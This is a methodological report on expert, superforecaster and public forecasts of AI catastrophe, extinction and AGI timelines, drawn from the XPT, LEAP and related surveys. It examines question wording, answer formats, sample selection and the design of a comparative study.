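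Panels lose members, and the people who leave may differ from those who stay. In LEAP, the number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by another 4% by the third. LEAP also lets participants compare their forecasts with other people's. This helps them learn, but it makes later agreement harder to interpret, since some may just have moved towards the group.

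### How the XPT and LEAP worked

The XPT combined near-term questions and reciprocal scoring with several months of debate among its 169 participants. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction. The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants gave their forecasts privately, before seeing anyone else's.
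2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the fields. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers combined superforecaster and expert teams, and participants revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to revise.

Everyone forecast the main extinction and catastrophe risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection of the shorter-run questions, and some chose to answer all 45. They explained their reasoning at each stage, writing more than five million words. The organisers rewarded accuracy and also gave prizes for written reasons, to encourage arguments that would improve other people's forecasts.

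Only the first-stage forecasts, which are made privately, are fully independent. Later ones may be better informed, but they also reflect persuasion, deference to teammates and perhaps tiredness. The first-stage forecasts are therefore the better starting point for comparing superforecasters with experts, while the final ones are better for finding each group's considered view.

LEAP replaces the long debate with short surveys, sent out roughly once a month. Each has five or six questions and should take an expert 30 to 40 minutes. Murphy and colleagues began it in June 2025 and planned to run it for at least three years, with earlier questions repeated starting in the second year. On many numerical questions, participants give a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 50% chance of containing the answer. They also explain their forecasts in writing.

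Invited experts could recommend others, which added 172 people to the invitation list. Good Judgment helped the team find 67 superforecasters, of whom 60 took part. For the public sample, the team invited about 2,600 people from its earlier studies, then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people with no education beyond high school. About 1,400 took part.

The team weights the public's answers by age, gender, race, income, education and political party. For example, if a group makes up 10% of the respondents but 20% of the population, each respondent in that group counts double. Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured. People who enjoy long online surveys, for instance, may have different views on AI than others of the same age, income and party.

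Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 per survey. The team also awards prizes for accuracy, measured with proper scoring rules, and for the best written explanations. People and language models judge the explanations by criteria that the team keeps secret so that nobody can write to please the judges.

LEAP also gives everyone background figures so that they don't start from very different facts, but these figures can mislead. In one survey, participants read that generative AI assisted with 2% of US work hours, a figure from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, so anyone who started from 2% and added expected growth may have forecast too low a number.

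### The LEAP question about rapid progress

LEAP's first survey described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, writes Pulitzer-quality novels, and does years of research in days, weeks or months. Respondents predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best description of AI progress. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

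A reader named Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, set it out in detail. The report and the survey had mixed up three questions:

- How likely is it that progress will be rapid?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Panelists had to estimate a share of people. A footnote in the report described their answers as the probability that the panel would choose "rapid", but the main text presented them as the probability that progress would be rapid.

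These numbers can be very different. In titotal's example, an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it if progress isn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. If the panel instead has a 10% chance of error in either direction, the probability is 28%.

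Now suppose the expert expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. The best estimate of that share depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty is the squared error, as it was in LEAP, the expert should answer with the probability-weighted average of the two figures, again 36%. If the penalty is the absolute error, the best answer is 20%, because that is the more likely outcome. Few people would work this out during a survey.

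Even a perfectly calculated answer of 23% would reveal little about what a panelist believes. They might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, or they might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid.

Some panelists probably also answered the wrong question. The scenario descriptions ran to about three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread the question. The published average therefore probably mixes answers to at least two questions, and revising the report cannot separate them.

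The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Karger and his colleague Connacher Murphy also defended the design. They argued that the institute could not objectively score a direct question, because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but it can score predictions of the panel's answers. Karger added that even if a panelist will say "rapid" whatever happens, it still helps to know what that panelist expects the other experts to say.

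Titotal accepted the need for questions that can be scored but thought the survey should also have asked for people's own beliefs. A 50% answer might come from someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. Titotal suggested asking first how likely each scenario is, then which one the panel will probably choose, and then what share of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid. The first answer would show what the person believes. The institute could still score the other two, so scoring is a good reason to ask about the panel but not to leave out the direct question.

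Karger also objected that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. Titotal agreed that the rest of the report stood, since the mistake concerned one question out of 18. But only a handful of the 18 were about AI progress in general, and this one came closest to asking whether AI would soon transform the world.

Bouchard also criticized the choice of scenarios. Even in the "slow" one, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher, so a panelist who expected less had no suitable option. Each scenario also combines very different abilities, so if AI reaches the "rapid" level in software and research by 2030 while robots stay at the "slow" level, each panelist will have to decide which matters more.

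### How the answer format changes tiny probabilities

The XPT report describes an even larger effect of wording. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn will become US president, then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, which is 750,000 times lower than the original answer, and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

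The follow-up gave people examples and also had them write odds instead of percentages, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the drop. Some of the drop may have come from people picking a number off the list to mean "extremely unlikely". Karger said that when the institute removed the lowest examples in later work, several people chose the lowest number that remained.

Percentages can be just as misleading. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, she called herself an optimist and said it was perhaps 15%. A percentage that sounds small can be an enormous risk, and people rarely need to tell a 1% chance from a 1-in-a-million chance in everyday life.

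Asking for odds does not necessarily bring answers closer to the truth. Superforecasters and experts in the XPT both put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 1 in 25,000 by 2100. When asked for odds, the public put the chance of extinction from all causes combined at 1 in 15 million, which is 600 times lower. If the estimate for natural causes is even roughly right, the public's answer was much too low.

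Reference points can help, though. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below 1 in a million. After he told her the chance of dying from lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. One good guess proves little, but researchers can repeat this with many rare causes of death to learn which question format gives the most accurate answers. Atanasov was leading such an experiment at the time of the interview in 2024.

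The institute had not yet tried the two formats on superforecasters or AI experts. Both groups should be less sensitive to format than the public, since superforecasters are used to working with probabilities and many of the experts had already settled on an estimate. But the two groups' medians for AI extinction differed only about eightfold, and a change of format that affected one group slightly more than the other could create or hide a gap of that size.

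Some participants also answered exactly zero. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* reports that zeros made up 3% to 6% of the answers to four extinction questions in the XPT, and that superforecasters gave at least two-thirds of them. Someone who answers zero may think extinction is impossible or be rounding down from 1 in a million. Zeros have little effect on a median, but small probabilities are often averaged with a geometric mean, which becomes zero if even one answer is zero. Researchers therefore need to decide how to treat zeros before seeing the data.

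### A design for comparing the three groups

Before surveying superforecasters, AI experts and top market users about AI, the organisers would need to decide who qualifies for each group. Superforecasters could qualify through Good Judgment's official status, and AI experts through publications or technical and policy jobs that the organisers list in advance. Market users might qualify by making a profit across at least 100 separate events over two years, with gains in both halves of that period. The organisers should exclude accounts that profit mainly from arbitrage or run without human decisions. Users in the top 2% of Metaculus could form a separate subgroup, since their rank measures accuracy. The organisers would keep people who qualify for more than one group and report the results with and without them.

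Everyone would then answer the same questions privately, before any discussion. The questions should cover deaths of more than 10% of humanity from AI, human extinction from AI, an AI takeover with or without mass deaths, and the arrival of AGI under one written definition. Participants would give their own probability and then predict each group's median, with a prize for accurate predictions. A random half of each group would answer in percentages and the other half in odds, to show whether the format affects some groups more than others. After each main question, participants would pick the sentence that best describes what their answer means. Karger and colleagues used comprehension and attention checks in their 2021 experiment and excluded 67 of 1,479 people for failing them. A check like this could have caught the confusion in LEAP.

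The study would also need a short test of AI-specific forecasting skill. A good test would ask 40 questions about AI that will resolve within six months and score the forecasts then. Questions that have already resolved would give quicker results, but people could remember the answers or look them up. With 40 questions, the test could detect only fairly large differences between groups. If the gap between two groups' Brier scores typically varies by 0.1 from one question to the next, an average gap of less than about 0.03 could easily be chance. More participants wouldn't help much, because they would all be answering the same 40 questions.

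Differences in accuracy or risk estimates might come from how much people know about AI rather than which group they belong to. The organisers could measure that knowledge with a ten-question factual quiz and a question about how many hours a week people spend using or studying AI systems. Self-rated expertise would be less useful, because a machine-learning researcher and a sports bettor may have very different ideas of what it means to know a lot about AI.

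Anonymity matters because employees of AI companies may not be free to give a high estimate of the danger in public, and traders may not want to reveal their bets. An outside organisation could check participants' records and give each person a code, so that researchers could follow the same person over several years without knowing their identity. Participants should also declare any open bets on AI, since someone with money on a question might hope that the published survey will move the price.

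About 100 people per group would be a reasonable target. Individual estimates of extinction risk vary so much that they are best compared on a scale where each step is a factor of ten. If the standard deviation within each group is one step, 100 people per group would give about an 80% chance of detecting a threefold difference between any two groups, after correcting for the three pairwise comparisons. Detecting a twofold difference would take about 240 per group. If the standard deviation were two steps, detecting even a threefold difference would take almost 400 per group.

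Superforecasters would be the hardest group to recruit, since 100 of them is about half of Good Judgment's network. With 60 superforecasters, as in LEAP, and 100 people in each of the other groups, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 3.5-fold or more.

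## What each group has said about AI risk and timelines

In 2022, the median superforecaster in the XPT put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%. Their median chances of AI-caused extinction were 0.38% and 3%. Later surveys have mostly asked about other events, and the order has reversed on some of them. By mid-2026, superforecasters gave a higher chance than experts of a deadly or very costly AI incident, and a slightly earlier date for AGI.

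### Catastrophe and extinction in the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute has published two conflicting counts of the participants. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI risk results with the institute, reported 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the same write-up gives medians for 88 superforecasters. In September 2025, the institute reported 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and only these totals fit the data. Most of the experts specialised in risks other than AI, so the AI expert medians come from about 30 people. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

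| Event caused by AI | Group | People | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio fell to about 37 for 2050 and about 8 for 2100, probably in part because superforecasters expected advanced AI to arrive later. The 2030 ratio also depends on how people write down very small probabilities, such as 0.0001%, or one in a million.

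Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate shows roughly how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to kill almost everyone. For 2100, the result is 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts, so they disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause mass deaths, and much less about whether such a catastrophe would kill almost everyone. For 2050, the gap is wider, at 4% and 22%. These are ratios of medians, so they may not match any one person's view.

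Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but less likely to cause extinction. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI. They put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.074%, about a fifth of their figure for AI.

In both groups, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of AI risk. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave medians of 0.24% for extinction by 2100 and 3% for catastrophe. Their extinction median was below that of superforecasters as a whole. The top fifth of superforecasters gave medians of 0.088% for extinction and 1.82% for catastrophe. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people, so each of their medians is one person's answer.

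In the follow-up survey that assumed AGI by 2070, the two groups' estimates of extinction risk were proportionally closer. The AI experts' estimate for 2100 rose from 2% to 6% and the superforecasters' from 0.225% to 1%, so the ratio between them fell from about nine to six. For extinction by 2200, the estimates were 7% and 3%, a ratio of just over two. Part of this narrowing may be due to the follow-up's broader wording, which included causes other than AI. If both groups added the same amount for those causes, the ratio would shrink even if their views on AI stayed the same.

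### The 2025 pilot on AI research

In 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 8 AI forecasting specialists and 10 superforecasters about one way AI might quickly become dangerous. The two organisations asked whether AI systems that do AI research would greatly speed up AI progress, and what would happen to society if they did.

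The survey measured progress by growth in "effective compute", which combines more computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Respondents estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

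| Event | Experts (8) | Superforecasters (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

Almost all the change between the first two rows came from the superforecasters. They regarded success on month-long projects as strong evidence that progress would speed up, while the AI experts' median hardly changed. Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many respondents already expected that to happen by 2027. The groups disagreed more about a scenario in which a panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers. In that case, the AI experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while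 some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The extreme events included a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, so the ratio between their estimates stayed almost the same. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were split on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most extreme results.

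With so few people, a few different answers could change these medians a lot. The superforecasters' median is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth highest answers, and on several questions the participants differed by factors of a hundred or more. METR chose the specialists for research experience in machine learning or experience in forecasting AI, and all eight had done some forecasting of AI trends. They may have had stronger views about rapid progress than a typical AI researcher.

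### Risk estimates in 2026

In LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, participants estimated the chance of a much milder disaster, an AI-driven event that would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median estimates of 70% for superforecasters, 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median 50% chance that the event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035, and a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying each group's overall estimate by 50% gives a chance by 2035 of about 35% for superforecasters and 31% for experts. Respondents thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

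A forecaster can give a high estimate here and a very low one for extinction without contradiction. An AI catastrophe, as the institute defines it, would have to kill about 800 million people, while a single failure in a power grid or hospital network could kill 50.

The ninth wave also covered AI catastrophe itself, with separate forecasts for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. The scenarios ranged from AI as a capable assistant to AI that matches or surpasses the best humans. The median expert gave these chances that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years:

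| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's summary of the wave gives no superforecaster medians for this question, so it doesn't show whether the fivefold or sixfold gap from 2022 has closed. The two groups do now agree closely on milder harms.

The experts' estimates look lower than in 2022. The AI experts in the XPT put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 12% without assuming any particular speed of progress, which is higher than the LEAP experts' figure for rapid progress. An expert who gave slow, moderate and rapid progress chances of 40%, 45% and 15%, and put the risk under each at 2%, 5% and 10% respectively, would have an overall estimate of about 4.6%. The two surveys recruited their experts differently, which could account for much of the drop.

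If AI progress is rapid, the median LEAP expert sees a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of catastrophe from any cause at 9.05%, and their estimate for AI was about a quarter of that. Some LEAP respondents argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that it was hard to imagine a disaster without AI. Others thought the main non-AI dangers would remain large on their own.

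LEAP's ninth wave also covered political harms. The Economist Intelligence Unit classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian, and the median expert and superforecaster both expected that number to stay about the same through 2040. But the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them if AI progress is rapid, because AI could strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

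### The safety leaders' higher figure

In February 2026, leaders and researchers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a meeting on those subjects. Fifty-nine allowed the organisers to publish their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

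| Who answered | Date | Event by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | October 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | October 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% |
| LEAP experts, assuming slow progress | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2% |
| LEAP experts, assuming rapid progress | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 10% |
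| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 25% |

The safety leaders are a highly selected group. People who think the danger is tiny have little reason to build a career around it, and organisers are more likely to invite people who take it seriously, so a high median is unsurprising whatever the true level of risk. Some attendees had probably also read colleagues' memos on these subjects before answering.

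The wording also raises the figure, because the question included disempowerment without deaths and didn't require AI to be the cause. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another said they would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. These two could expect the same future and give very different answers. Samotsvety's 25% was also for an AI takeover, not extinction, which suggests that wording matters a good deal, though its members had also chosen to work on the question. To separate the effect of wording from the effect of who answered, the safety leaders and a broader group would need to answer identical questions.

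### AGI forecasts in 2022

The XPT's main AGI question was about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is known for his work on the dangers of superintelligent AI. Participants gave the probability that Bostrom would affirm by a certain date that AGI exists. Hadshar reports these medians:

| Group | People | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
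| Experts from all fields | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Both groups thought AGI was likely by 2100, and they disagreed mostly about the first half of the century. Only five AI experts answered, so their 46% estimate for 2050 is weak evidence of what the field as a whole believes.

Participants also forecast when a single AI system would pass four tests. It would have to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with people trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions well across many fields, and solve programming problems like those in job interviews. It would also have to learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The median superforecaster expected this in 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The median was 2046 both for all experts and for AI experts, and both ranges started in 2029.

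A survey after the tournament produced much longer timelines for AGI, which the organisers now defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. The median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13% among 78 superforecasters and 20% among 23 AI experts. About 30 of the same superforecasters had earlier given a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2050. The extra 20 years should have raised the estimate, so the new definition or the larger group of respondents must have more than offset that increase.

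Another pair of questions from the same survey produced contradictory medians. The organisers defined "transformative AI" as any scenario in which world GDP in one year exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. Superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of this happening by 2070, and AI experts gave 15%. The organisers also asked, without using the term, whether GDP would grow that fast in any year up to 2100, and the medians were 3% and 5%. The chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070, because the longer period includes the shorter one. Some respondents must have answered inconsistently, perhaps because they took "transformative AI" to mean something likelier than 15% growth. The five AI experts who forecast the same growth by 2100 during the tournament had put its chance at 25%.

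### How the timelines came together

LEAP's fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, covered narrower signs of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33% of the hardest problems on a programming test by the end of 2030. A quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60%. A new OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

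Participants also predicted when three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median was 2032 for experts, 2033 for superforecasters and 2031 for the public. Experts forecast that the capacity of the world's largest data centres would grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030. Superforecasters forecast 86, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The institute concluded that experts and superforecasters agreed on most questions, and that experts tended to expect more progress when the two groups disagreed.

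The eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included AGI directly. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile human professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and by the standards of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

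| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that most LEAP panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% | Not given |
| Year when they agree, if they do so before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | Not given |
| Year when AI succeeds on 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Length of task on which AI succeeds 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

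The AGI question concerns the date when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which may differ from the date when someone builds it. A respondent who expects AGI in 2042, followed by five years of argument about whether it meets the definition, should answer 2047. The respondent also has to guess how the panel will judge a system that excels at most jobs but does poorly at a few. This wording avoids one problem with LEAP's earlier question about rapid progress, because participants estimated the chance of a majority rather than the share of panelists who would choose an answer. A footnote to the same post adds some uncertainty by describing a stricter standard, in which AI outperforms top humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

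The median years also apply only if the panel agrees before 2100. Experts gave an 80% chance of that, and a 50% chance that any such agreement would come by 2050, so their overall chance of agreement by 2050 is 40%. They gave a 75% chance that any agreement before 2100 would come by 2065, which makes 60% overall. Their overall median is therefore between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if the probability rises steadily. For superforecasters, the same calculation gives a 40% chance of agreement by 2047. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers.

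In 2022, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance of AGI by 2050, and the equivalent figure in 2026 was a little over 40%. Experts gave 45.5% in 2022 and about 40% in 2026. The gap seems to have closed because superforecasters moved towards the experts, whose forecasts barely changed. The comparison is very rough, since the two surveys used different definitions and polled different people, and no more than 15 experts answered the 2022 question.

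Superforecasters expected faster progress on software than the experts did. The eight-hour forecast refers to METR's "time horizon", the length of the longest tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a human expert. When the survey began, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. METR raised the figure to 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, just before the survey closed. A two-year difference between the medians is small for a forecast of this kind, but in 2022 superforecasters expected the four-test AI system 14 years later than experts did.

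The AI safety leaders expected AGI much sooner. Their median year was 2033, and 73% gave at least an even chance of AGI by 2035. The organisers had defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition is harder to meet than LEAP's in that it includes physical jobs, but easier in that it allows AI to fail at some occupations entirely. Several leaders said that including physical jobs had made their dates later. The difference in definitions therefore seems unlikely to explain the 17-year gap, although part of the gap could come from how long LEAP respondents expected the panel to take to agree.

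### The economists' study

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, that added academic economists to the usual groups. The sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Of the 4,866 economists and AI experts the team contacted, only 3% finished it, compared with 70% of the superforecasters. The team reweighted only the economists' answers to match the invitation list.

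Participants estimated how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by the end of 2030. On average, superforecasters gave rapid progress a 12.6% chance, the lowest of any group, and slow progress 45%. Economists gave rapid progress 14% and slow progress 38.6%, while the public gave them 18.1% and 40.8%. As in LEAP's first survey, respondents judged which scenario a panel of experts would choose, so these figures may differ from their own estimates of progress.

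These results don't fully fit with the AGI forecasts from LEAP's eighth wave, in which superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did. Superforecasters may have changed their minds over the winter, or the two surveys may have reached different members of the pool. The questions also differ. The rapid scenario has a deadline of 2030 and requires capable robots as well as excellent software, so a person could doubt it and still expect AGI in the 2040s.

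The groups also made similar forecasts of economic growth, except when they assumed rapid AI progress. The table gives median forecasts of annual US GDP growth for 2045–2049.

| Group | People who forecast growth | Chance of rapid progress by 2030 (middle half of answers) | Expected growth | Growth if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 64 | 7–20% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 47 | 5–20% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
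| Superforecasters | 35 | 5–15% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 261 | 5–25% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

An economy that grows at 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, while one that grows at 5.3% doubles in about 13. Even the AI experts' median is far below the explosive growth that some economic models predict if AI can replace human labour. Superforecasters' median was closer to the economists', though they gave growth above 10% in the rapid scenario a higher probability than economists did. Karger and colleagues found more disagreement within groups than between them. They attributed most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy to different beliefs about what powerful AI would do to the economy, and less to different beliefs about how soon it would arrive.

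The study also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047. That is close to the LEAP medians, so the safety leaders' estimate of 2033 looks unusually early even among AI specialists.

LEAP's tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered the benefits of AI and added no forecasts of catastrophe or AGI dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The experts forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. Superforecasters and the public expected the same pattern, but with smaller differences between the scenarios. Most groups expected little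 change in life satisfaction.

In the ninth wave, the median expert had also given a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 in the rapid scenario. This is compatible with a forecast of much longer lives, because someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe can still expect a good outcome in most of the remaining 90%, and a median forecast of life expectancy mainly reflects those outcomes.

### Attitudes towards AI

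Superforecasters were the most optimistic group about AI's overall effect on the United States, according to LEAP's eighth wave.

| Share of respondents who expect AI to... | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a somewhat or very positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| Make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

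The panel includes about 60 superforecasters, so the margin of error on their 69.8% is roughly 12 points either way. Their difference from the experts could therefore be due to chance, but their difference from the public is much larger than the margin of error. In the next wave, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of a major AI harm event by 2050. The two views are compatible, since a technology can cause a deadly accident and still do more good than harm over 20 years.

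Experts and superforecasters have both raised their forecasts of AI's impact since 2025. The institute asked them twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. The public's average hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Individually, 74% of respondents stayed within one level of their first forecast.

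The scale measures importance, which could be good or bad. The XPT's organisers came closer to measuring concern when they asked people how they would spend money and effort on reducing existential risk. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers' time. When asked to allocate $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on catastrophic risks, experts again put AI first. Superforecasters did so at the start of the tournament, but afterwards they put nuclear risk first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters thought AI risk was underfunded, even if nuclear risk deserved more money in total.

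## Whether skill at political forecasting should carry over to AI

In 2022, someone who trusted superforecasters would have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2%, and someone who trusted AI experts would have put it at 12%. The usual argument for trusting superforecasters is their record on political questions. It depends on six premises:

1. Superforecasters were more accurate than other people, including experts.
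2. They were more accurate because of skill, not luck.
3. The skill is general, so it isn't limited to the subjects on which they showed it.
4. It works for technology.
5. It works over decades.
6. It works for events that have never happened before.

Most of the evidence comes from tournaments on world politics whose questions had deadlines at most about a year away, so there is less evidence for the later items on the list.

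### Skill and luck

Some forecasters who were not superforecasters also showed lasting skill. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 volunteers who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project for two years. They ranked the volunteers after the first 25 questions closed, when each person had answered about 15, and compared the best 100 with the worst 100 on the questions that closed later. The best 100 stayed ahead for the rest of the two years, by an average of more than half a standard deviation.

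Talent doesn't explain all of that gap. The project had randomly assigned some volunteers to teams or to training in probability, and both improved accuracy. The best 100 probably included more than their share of these volunteers.

It also takes many questions to measure forecasting skill. The volunteers' scores across 199 questions reached 0.88 on a measure of consistency that runs from 0 to 1. That is high, but it corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.04 between scores on any two questions, so a handful of good forecasts is almost no evidence of a person's ability.

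About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, as Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. If the top 2% had got there purely by luck, only about 2% of them would have stayed there the next year. Among all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65. If scores follow a bell curve, that correlation would keep only about a quarter of the top 2% in place. Superforecasters joined elite teams after their first good year, which may explain much of the difference between a quarter and 70%.

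### How general the skill is

Mellers and colleagues also sorted the questions by region, by format and by how long they stayed open. People who forecast well on one kind tended to do well on the others, and a single underlying factor explained much of the variation. This is good evidence of a general skill at forecasting world affairs. But IARPA chose all the questions from politics and economics, and they stayed open for 109 days on average and 418 at most.

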